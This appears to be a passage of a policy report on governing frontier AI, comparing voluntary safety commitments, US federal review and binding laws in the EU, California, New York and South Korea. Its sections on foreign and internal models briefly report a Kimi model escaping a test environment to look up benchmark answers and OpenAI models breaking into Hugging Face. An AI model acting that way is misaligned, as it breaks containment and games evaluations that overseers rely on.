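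*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when firms would hold back without government intervention. That September, Amodei had proposed slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up, and Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk had voiced support. In the model, two firms choose how fast to advance while safety research advances at a fixed, slower pace. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of disaster that would end their profits.

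The results resemble the three ranges of the simple game. If firms respond only to the current state of the race, racing is the only stable outcome when the risk is low. Racing and restraint are both stable at intermediate risk, and only restraint survives when the risk is high. The model also gives the risk above which both firms would earn more from joint restraint than from joint racing. For a constant risk, it is

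(1 − g) × (α − β),

where g is the speed of safety research as a share of the firms' top speed, and α − β is the rate at which profits grow if both race. If safety research moves at half the firms' top speed and racing raises profits by 20% a year, restraint pays only when the risk of disaster is above about 10% a year. The firms in this calculation count only their own lost profits. The public would suffer from the disaster too, so it should want restraint at a much lower risk.

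Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their internal capabilities, because a firm that abandons restraint can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The US framework does little to reveal these capabilities, since officials encouraged companies to submit models close to release.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models voluntary commitments directly. It builds on *To regulate or not* (2019), in which pairs of teams race for a large prize. Unsafe development is cheaper and faster, but a team that uses it may lose everything. If unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast, two of them collect prizes 1.5 times as often as two safe teams, so the extra speed is worth it as long as the risk of losing everything is below one third. If the risk is above about 78%,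 safe development wins without intervention. Between these levels, the teams would do better if all were safe, but unsafe development spreads because teams that choose it beat safe rivals.

Han and colleagues then let each team promise to be safe before the race. A team that refuses faces no punishment, but the other team or an outside institution can slow down one that promises and cheats. In simulations with 100 participants who tend to copy whoever is doing well, the strategy that takes over in the lower part of the middle range is to promise safety, punish cheats, and develop unsafely if the other team won't promise. It works because refusing to promise brings no advantage over a team that plays this way. When punishing slows the punisher as much as the cheat, some cheats survive.

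The Accord and the Paris Call contain promises but no penalty for breaking them, so these results give little support to either. The model also probably makes unsafe development look better than it is, because in the model an accident hurts only the team that took the risk. When Han and colleagues describe risk-taking as socially beneficial, they don't count harm to the public.

Experiments suggest that companies trailing their rivals are the most likely to break voluntary commitments. In one experimental game, described in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a safe choice moves a player forward by 1 step and an unsafe choice by 1.5, but every unsafe choice adds to the risk of losing all winnings. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that human players chose unsafe development more often when they were behind. If companies behave like these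 players, the leading developers, which sign most of the commitments, have the least need to break them.

### What happened in other industries

The American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme was close to a scheme without penalties. The industry's trade association started it in 1989, after the share of the public with a favourable opinion of chemical companies had fallen from 30% to 14% in a decade, partly because of the deadly accident at Bhopal in India. Members had to adopt more than 100 management practices. They had to keep reducing waste, but the programme didn't specify by how much. Each firm assessed its own progress, and the association expelled nobody for falling short.

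*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members with other chemical firms from 1987 to 1996, using data on 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms. The data came from the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register of emissions that manufacturers are legally required to report. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, predicted each facility's emissions from its size and line of business, and measured how far its actual emissions differed from the prediction.

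Firms that polluted more than predicted were more likely to join. Members then improved more slowly than non-members in two of the four statistical models. In the other two, which allowed for fixed differences between firms or plants, joining had no significant effect. These results are good evidence that membership did not speed up improvement, but weaker evidence that it slowed improvement, since members may have reported their emissions more fully at the start.

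The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, while members continued at their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned public attention to non-members. A threat of new laws can also push both groups to cut emissions, and a comparison between them would miss that effect.

The EPA's 33/50 programme, by contrast, had numerical targets. It aimed to cut releases of the 17 chemicals it covered from their 1988 level by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995. The EPA invited 10,167 firms, and 1,294 joined. Between 1990 and 1996 releases fell by 59% among members and by 43% among the rest, but researchers disagree about how much of the gap the programme caused.

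- Khanna and Damon, in 1999, credited it with a reduction of less than 19%.
- Vidovic and Khanna, in 2007, found that the effect disappeared once they allowed for changes over time that affected all firms.
- Innes and Sam, who also allowed for such changes but studied a wider range of manufacturers, put the effect at over 45% of members' 1990 emissions, most of it in the first year.
- Bi and Khanna (2012), in *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, looked at which individual plants took part, not just which firms. Participating plants cut releases significantly faster, and the effect looked weaker in data on whole firms.

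The programme probably had some effect, but the highest estimate should be treated with caution. It is nearly three times the raw gap of 16 percentage points, so it depends heavily on the statistical model, including its correction for which firms chose to join.

A numerical target can also lead companies to choose the easiest method. *How Voluntary Environmental Programs Reduce Pollution* (McGuire, Hoang and Prakash, 2017) studied about 12,000 plants and found that members did more to prevent waste and to deal with it afterwards. Once the programme ended, only the increase in dealing with waste afterwards lasted, and it shifted towards treatment, the method the EPA liked least. An AI developer with a target for blocking harmful requests might similarly add another filter instead of making the model itself safer.

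Nuclear power offers a more successful case. King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees crediting the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. The institute had few members, which competed little with one another, and a government regulator backed it. It twice passed its findings about a plant to the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

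How regulators apply pressure also matters. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied American industrial plants that had promised to police their own compliance with environmental law. Plants were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with poor records were less likely to do so. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation cannot replace ordinary enforcement. Their findings suggest that regular inspection works better than a sudden threat, and cast some doubt on promises like those Anthropic made while its models were under export controls.

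Customers can also pressure companies to comply. Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, found that certified firms in China chose how fully to comply based partly on how closely customers monitored them and what sanctions they expected from customers.

### Which conditions frontier AI meets

In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King later wrote that in effective programmes, campaign groups or the threat of regulation push members to comply, someone impartial checks that they do, and members have a forum for revising the rules. The 33/50 evidence indicates that a measurable target also helps. Frontier AI only partly meets these conditions.

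| | Responsible Care, to 1996 | 33/50 | Frontier AI in the US, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable target | None; firms set their own | Cuts of a third, then half | Mostly deadlines for setting up controls |
| Outside check | Not required | Emissions reports required by law | Government tests by agreement; outside auditors due by 31 December |
| Legal pressure | Little behind the codes | Inspections and enforcement under other laws | Export controls and federal contracts |
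| Effect of joining | None found, possibly negative | Disputed, probably positive | Not measured |

The legal pressure on AI developers is strong but poorly targeted. In the game, a penalty works because it falls on developers who skip. If those who submit are just as likely to be penalized, the penalty gives them no reason to submit, and skipping is again the best choice. Anthropic's experience in June gives developers some reason to fear this. An official who wanted them to cooperate would make the consequences of skipping more predictable.

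AI has one clear advantage over the chemical industry. A handful of companies build the strongest models, so each can watch the others and has a large stake in the industry's reputation. Frontier AI is more like nuclear power in this respect, but AI companies compete much harder than the electricity companies did.

AI capabilities are also harder to measure consistently than pollution. Benzene emissions could be compared in pounds from 1988 to 1995, whereas a test of AI models' cyber capabilities can become too easy within months. Joining either pollution programme was voluntary, but both relied on emissions data that firms had to report by law. Federal law provides no similar public record of AI models' capabilities or accidents.

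High participation and good average performance are also weaker signs of success for AI schemes than for pollution schemes. If most chemical plants halve their emissions, people nearby breathe cleaner air even if some plants do nothing. But one AI developer that releases a dangerous model can undo much of the benefit of its rivals' caution.

The AI schemes will be hard to evaluate. Brouhle, Griffiths and Wolverton chose to study a metal-finishing programme in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of EPA Voluntary Programs* partly because it had explicit goals, a known starting level of pollution, and data on both members and non-members. The Accord could eventually provide clearer goals for AI, and published test results could provide a starting level. Non-members would be harder to find for comparison, because most of the leading American developers have already joined.

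## Models the voluntary process misses and what binding laws add

The August framework covers closed models that are close to release, and only if their developers cooperate. Several of the most capable models of 2026 fell outside it. The European Union, South Korea and some US states have laws that require more of developers, although these laws miss some models too.

### Developers who decline and developers abroad

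No leading American developer has publicly refused a US government review, but a refusal could easily stay private because neither side has to announce it. Companies do choose which voluntary schemes to join. Google and Meta, for example, signed the White House Accord but not the Paris Call.

A foreign company with no federal contracts has less reason to cooperate. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July the White House accused Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, of using banned Nvidia chips. After that, Moonshot had little to gain by offering Washington a preview of its next model. A preview would have been useful, because in August the previous model, Kimi K3, escaped a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online.

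China's own government may close part of this gap. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that in October the government proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates or mutates malware and limiting exports of AI tools that find software flaws. It is unclear whether the draft would apply to a general-purpose model whose weights anyone can download. Even if it did, it would let Chinese officials, not American ones, see the model early.

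### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the open-weight gap

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and published its weights on 4 November. Before the release, it removed cyber-related material from the training data and reinforcement learning environments, while keeping general coding skills. It said it did not want to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

Moonshot tested the effect of the cuts by training a similar version of Kimi K3.1 Pro without them. On Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, that version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%. The earlier Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%, so the cuts removed about one-sixth of the improvement. Moonshot reported that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model, scored 85.7%, which is higher than the released version but lower than the version without the cuts.

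This is real restraint by a company that no US scheme covers, but it has two weaknesses. Moonshot's aim is relative to other models, so each stronger model from a competitor lets Moonshot release a model with more hacking skill without breaking its word. The cuts also may not last, because anyone with the weights can cheaply train the model further, and Moonshot can't monitor that use or recall the files.

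Open-weight models are now about three to six months behind the best closed models, depending on the model and the measure. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the lag from the first day a publicly available closed model matched or beat the open model's score on a general capability index. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337 points and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. This lag was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights, and it grows daily until a stronger open model appears. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of tasks that models can complete and puts the gap at about 4.4 months.

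Both estimates compare open models with closed models that customers can use. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the gap between open models and the best private ones could be wider.

A 93-day lag leaves defenders little time. Anthropic keeps reported flaws secret for up to 135 days, so an open model of similar general ability could be released before some of those flaws are made public. The open model's hacking ability might lag further behind, especially if its developer filtered the training data.

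The leading American open-weight model is Amazon Ergo, released on 1 December. Raschka found that Claude Fable 5 had already reached Ergo's score when Anthropic released it on 9 June. Three days later, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5. Within six months of that ban, anyone abroad could download a model with a similar general score, though the index does not show whether Ergo can hack as well as Fable 5. Amazon has no announced testing agreement with CAISI, and the August framework exempts open-weight models, so neither of the main US arrangements clearly covered Ergo before its release.

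### Models that stay inside the company

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released. The manuscripts solve or make progress on 372 problems, according to *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026). *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. Outsiders learned what the model could do only because OpenAI chose to publish the manuscripts.

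Mythos Preview's hacking skill was a by-product of general improvement, so a leap in mathematics is a good reason to test a model's other abilities, even though mathematical skill is not dangerous in itself. It is unclear whether any government has done so. Executive Order 14409 counts its access period back from the date a model is released to trusted partners, so a model that never leaves the company has no date to count from. OpenAI could have asked officials whether the model met the threshold, but it did not have to.

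Unreleased models can also do harm, as one of the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July did. A Chinese legal commentary, Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), cites an investigation by security experts which found that OpenAI's team had noticed abnormal communications during testing in May but let the training run continue. A review shortly before release would have come too late to prevent the break-in.

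### Dangers other than hacking

A model that was ordinary at hacking but excellent at speeding up AI research, or at helping someone design a pathogen, would fall below the order's cyber threshold. OpenAI takes the danger of AI speeding up AI research seriously. Its June 2026 blueprint for a federal law describes "early signs of recursive self-improvement in today's systems", meaning that AI is already speeding up AI development.

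Recursive self-improvement would be hard to add to the classified tests because researchers have no agreed way to measure it, as Khan (2026) points out in a provision-by-provision review of OpenAI's blueprint in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Officials have not said how they would test for it, or for biological weapons, under the August framework's broader definition.

### How EU law identifies a model

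The EU's AI Act has the most detailed procedure. It applies extra duties to any "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", and Articles 51 and 52 set out how a model gets that label.

1. The law presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in total.
2. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or of learning that it will.
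3. With the notification, the developer may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the label stays.
4. The Commission can also designate a model itself, including one whose developer never notified it or one below the compute threshold. It may act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts.

Suppose a developer plans a training run of 7.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, spread evenly over 90 days. The run will pass the threshold on its thirteenth day, but the developer knows this as soon as it settles the plan. If it settles the plan on 1 March and starts training on 1 April, it must notify the Commission by 15 March, before the model exists. Under the US order, the first contact could come a month before trusted partners receive the finished model, or there could be no contact at all.

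Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that a developer contesting the label must use evidence about the model's capabilities, such as poor test results, and cannot cite its own small size. A developer whose model the Commission has designated can ask for reassessment only after six months and with new reasons, and customers may have moved on to a newer model by then.

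The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Commission's consolidated text marks the passages that the package changed, and none are in Articles 51 or 52, so the threshold is still 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

It is unclear how many models developers have notified to the European Commission. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but its explanation of its new powers gives no number. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Huxiu reports that more than 30 developers received one. Only those with systemic-risk models got extra questions about the stricter duties, so fewer than 30 companies may have notified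 a model, though one company can have several.

### What the EU can do with the label

Developers of these models must test them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model and require corrections. It can also restrict a model's sale or order a recall. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026).

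These powers depend on staff. Agence Europe reports that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety (*40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). By October the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). In November it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Commission prefers informal talks with developers and uses its formal powers only when talks are not enough, so a lack of fines in the first few months is weak evidence of how strict it will be.

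The law also has a gap for internal models. Huxiu argues that the main duties depend on a developer placing its model on the EU market, and that the Act's definition excludes models used for research or development before that point. The duty to notify, however, can begin before training does. OpenAI might therefore have had to give notice of its mathematics model, if it intended to release it, without owing any further duties while the model remained internal.

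Herbosch (2026) concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in, but that similar incidents in future may not have to be reported. One possible reason is that this break-in also involved a released model, and the duty would be harder to apply to an incident involving only unreleased models.

### California, New York and South Korea

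California and New York each have a law specifically for frontier developers, while South Korea covers them in a general AI law, the AI Basic Act. All three use a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU's.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | South Korea's AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 22 January 2026, with no fines for at least a year |
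| Models covered | Training compute above 10<sup>26</sup> | Training compute above 10<sup>26</sup> | Training compute of at least 10<sup>26</sup>, plus conditions on technology and risk |
| Developers with the heaviest duties | Annual revenue above $500 million | Annual revenue above $500 million | No revenue threshold for safety duties |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model | Assess and reduce risks, and send the results to the science ministry |
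| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | None fixed in the Act |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 30 million won, or about $20,000 |

Under SB 53, a developer determines for itself whether it has crossed the compute threshold and does not have to tell the state when it does, so the public usually learns about a model from the report the developer publishes on release. But large developers must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. If OpenAI's mathematics model passed the threshold, such a summary should reach the state even if OpenAI never releases the model, though the public would not see it.

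SB 53 also lets California's attorney general seek a fine if a large developer fails to follow its own published safety framework. A developer can still loosen its framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore would not have prevented Anthropic's February 2026 decision to drop its promise to pause.

A threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> may already be too high to cover some strong models. Raschka's model gallery lists Amazon Ergo with 1.1 trillion parameters, 55 billion of them active at a time. By the usual formula for training compute, Ergo would pass the EU threshold after about 30 trillion training tokens but would need about 300 trillion to pass California's. Unless reinforcement learning or other later training added an enormous amount of compute, Ergo is probably below California's threshold, even though it matches the score of a model the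 federal government restricted in June.

South Korea's penalties are weak. The ministry can fine a company only after it ignores an order to correct a breach of the safety duties, so a company that stays silent pays nothing until officials notice and act. The maximum EU fine for a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion would be $1.5 billion. The same company would earn enough to pay California's $1 million fine in about ten and a half minutes, and South Korea's 30 million won fine in about 13 seconds. It would probably worry more about bad publicity than about either of the smaller fines.

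### Comparison with the US federal process

| | US federal process | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | South Korea's AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must speak first | Nobody | The developer, to the Commission | The developer, to the public | The developer, to the ministry |
| What officials or developers measure | Hacking ability | Training compute, with other criteria for designation | Training compute and revenue | Training compute, technology and risk |
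| Is the standard public? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can a developer appeal? | The order provides no appeal | Yes, to the Commission and the EU courts | A court decides on any fine | Yes, in the courts |
| Penalty for silence | None in the order | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Up to $1 million per violation for large developers | Up to 30 million won, after an ignored order |

New York's law will work much like California's on all five points.

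Developers' duty to notify the government without being asked matters most to a government that wants to know which models exist. The Commission does not have to guess which companies are training large models, and a developer that fails to notify it risks a fine, while American officials depend on goodwill, news reports and the threat of export controls or lost contracts.

The US process has the advantage of measuring a danger directly. The other systems can publish their standard partly because they use compute, a simple number that developers can't game by training on the test questions. The EU tries to get both benefits by using compute to find models and then arguing about them on the basis of capability, but in practice it still depends on developers' judgement. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) objects that companies decide for themselves what "safe" means,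 which results are conclusive and when to stop testing. It proposes a public taxonomy that would make companies disclose these choices without dictating them.

Binding laws also help with foreign and open-weight models, but mainly before release. The AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The Act's exemptions for open-source models do not cover those with systemic risk. Moonshot would therefore have to notify the Commission if training Kimi K3.1 Pro took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. After release, a recall order could not delete the copies people had already downloaded, and a fine would have little effect on a company with no business in Europe.

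### The case against binding rules

A common objection is that legal thresholds go out of date. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the EU's threshold reflected the technology of 2023 and that tens of models would soon exceed it. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. Article 51 lets the Commission change the threshold without a new law, and developers can argue that a particular model is harmless. But both processes take work, and the 165 models forecast to exceed 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP by the end of 2028 would amount to about four for each of the AI Office's 40 safety staff. The Commission should raise the threshold and rely more on designation to cover smaller models that turn out to be dangerous.

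Another concern is the cost of audits and pre-release tests, which Khan calls a tollbooth for start-ups trying to enter the frontier. California and New York partly avoid this problem by reserving their heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and companies that can fund a frontier training run can usually afford to write a report. Cost is a stronger objection to mandatory outside testing, because qualified testers are scarce. Khan notes that with only about five frontier laboratories, a government team might be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors.

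Binding rules are also slow to change. An American agency that revises one must normally publish a proposal, take comments and explain its decision. Khan gives the example of a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, where officials had still not settled four years later which incidents companies must report. A cyber test can become too easy in much less time. But the same procedure makes it harder for the industry to rewrite the rules in private, and it lets companies plan. The August framework was quick to write but left companies unsure whom to contact. A statute could fix the duty to notify and let a technical agency update the tests.

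*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines a system in which developers need approval before they release a model. An agency would probably need clear authority from Congress to run such a system, because US courts are reluctant to let agencies settle major economic and political questions under vague laws. The White House could not simply turn Executive Order 14409 into a licensing system.

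Free speech is the other legal problem. In 1996, a federal court treated the source code of an encryption program called Snuffle as speech, and the requirement that its author get an export licence as a possible restraint on that speech. The case never reached the Supreme Court, so the question is still open. Mark and Scher think that the US Constitution probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights, which direct a machine rather than communicate ideas to people. They conclude that courts would probably accept an approval system with proper procedural safeguards.

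These arguments apply much less to the laws now in force. SB 53 requires developers to publish and report, but not to get permission before releasing a model. A company could still claim that the state is forcing it to speak, but that differs from the argument against licensing.

### Federal bills and the proposed override of state laws

Congress has not passed a federal version of these laws. By September 2026, members had introduced dozens of AI bills in both chambers, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). Some would go well beyond the executive order. The Congressional Research Service points to the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, which would require pre-release evaluation of certain models.

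Two drafts have attracted the most attention. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would write existing federal programmes into law and override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that the draft does too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a stronger draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

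Developers want a federal law too, but they disagree about how strong it should be. OpenAI's blueprint would require CAISI to evaluate models before release, but CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The strength of the requirement would therefore depend on whether CAISI had enough staff to finish evaluations on time. Under Anthropic's plan, published eight days later, the government could stop or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests, which is why Khan compares the plan to the approval of aircraft.

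The timing of an override may matter as much as its content. SB 53 already works, while many of the tests a federal system would need do not yet exist. Khan warns that if Congress overrides state laws first, there could be a period with no working rules. Under a three-year override, California could stop receiving reports on internal models before any federal office was ready to take them. Congress could avoid this by delaying the override until the federal duties take effect.

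State AI laws remain in force for now. In a December 2025 executive order, Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, but an executive order cannot repeal them. Trahan's party, the Democrats, won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and takes control in January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the change but thinks a federal standard is possible. Bills that have not passed lapse when the new Congress begins, so supporters of both drafts will have to start again, and Trump can still veto any bill that goes further than he wants.
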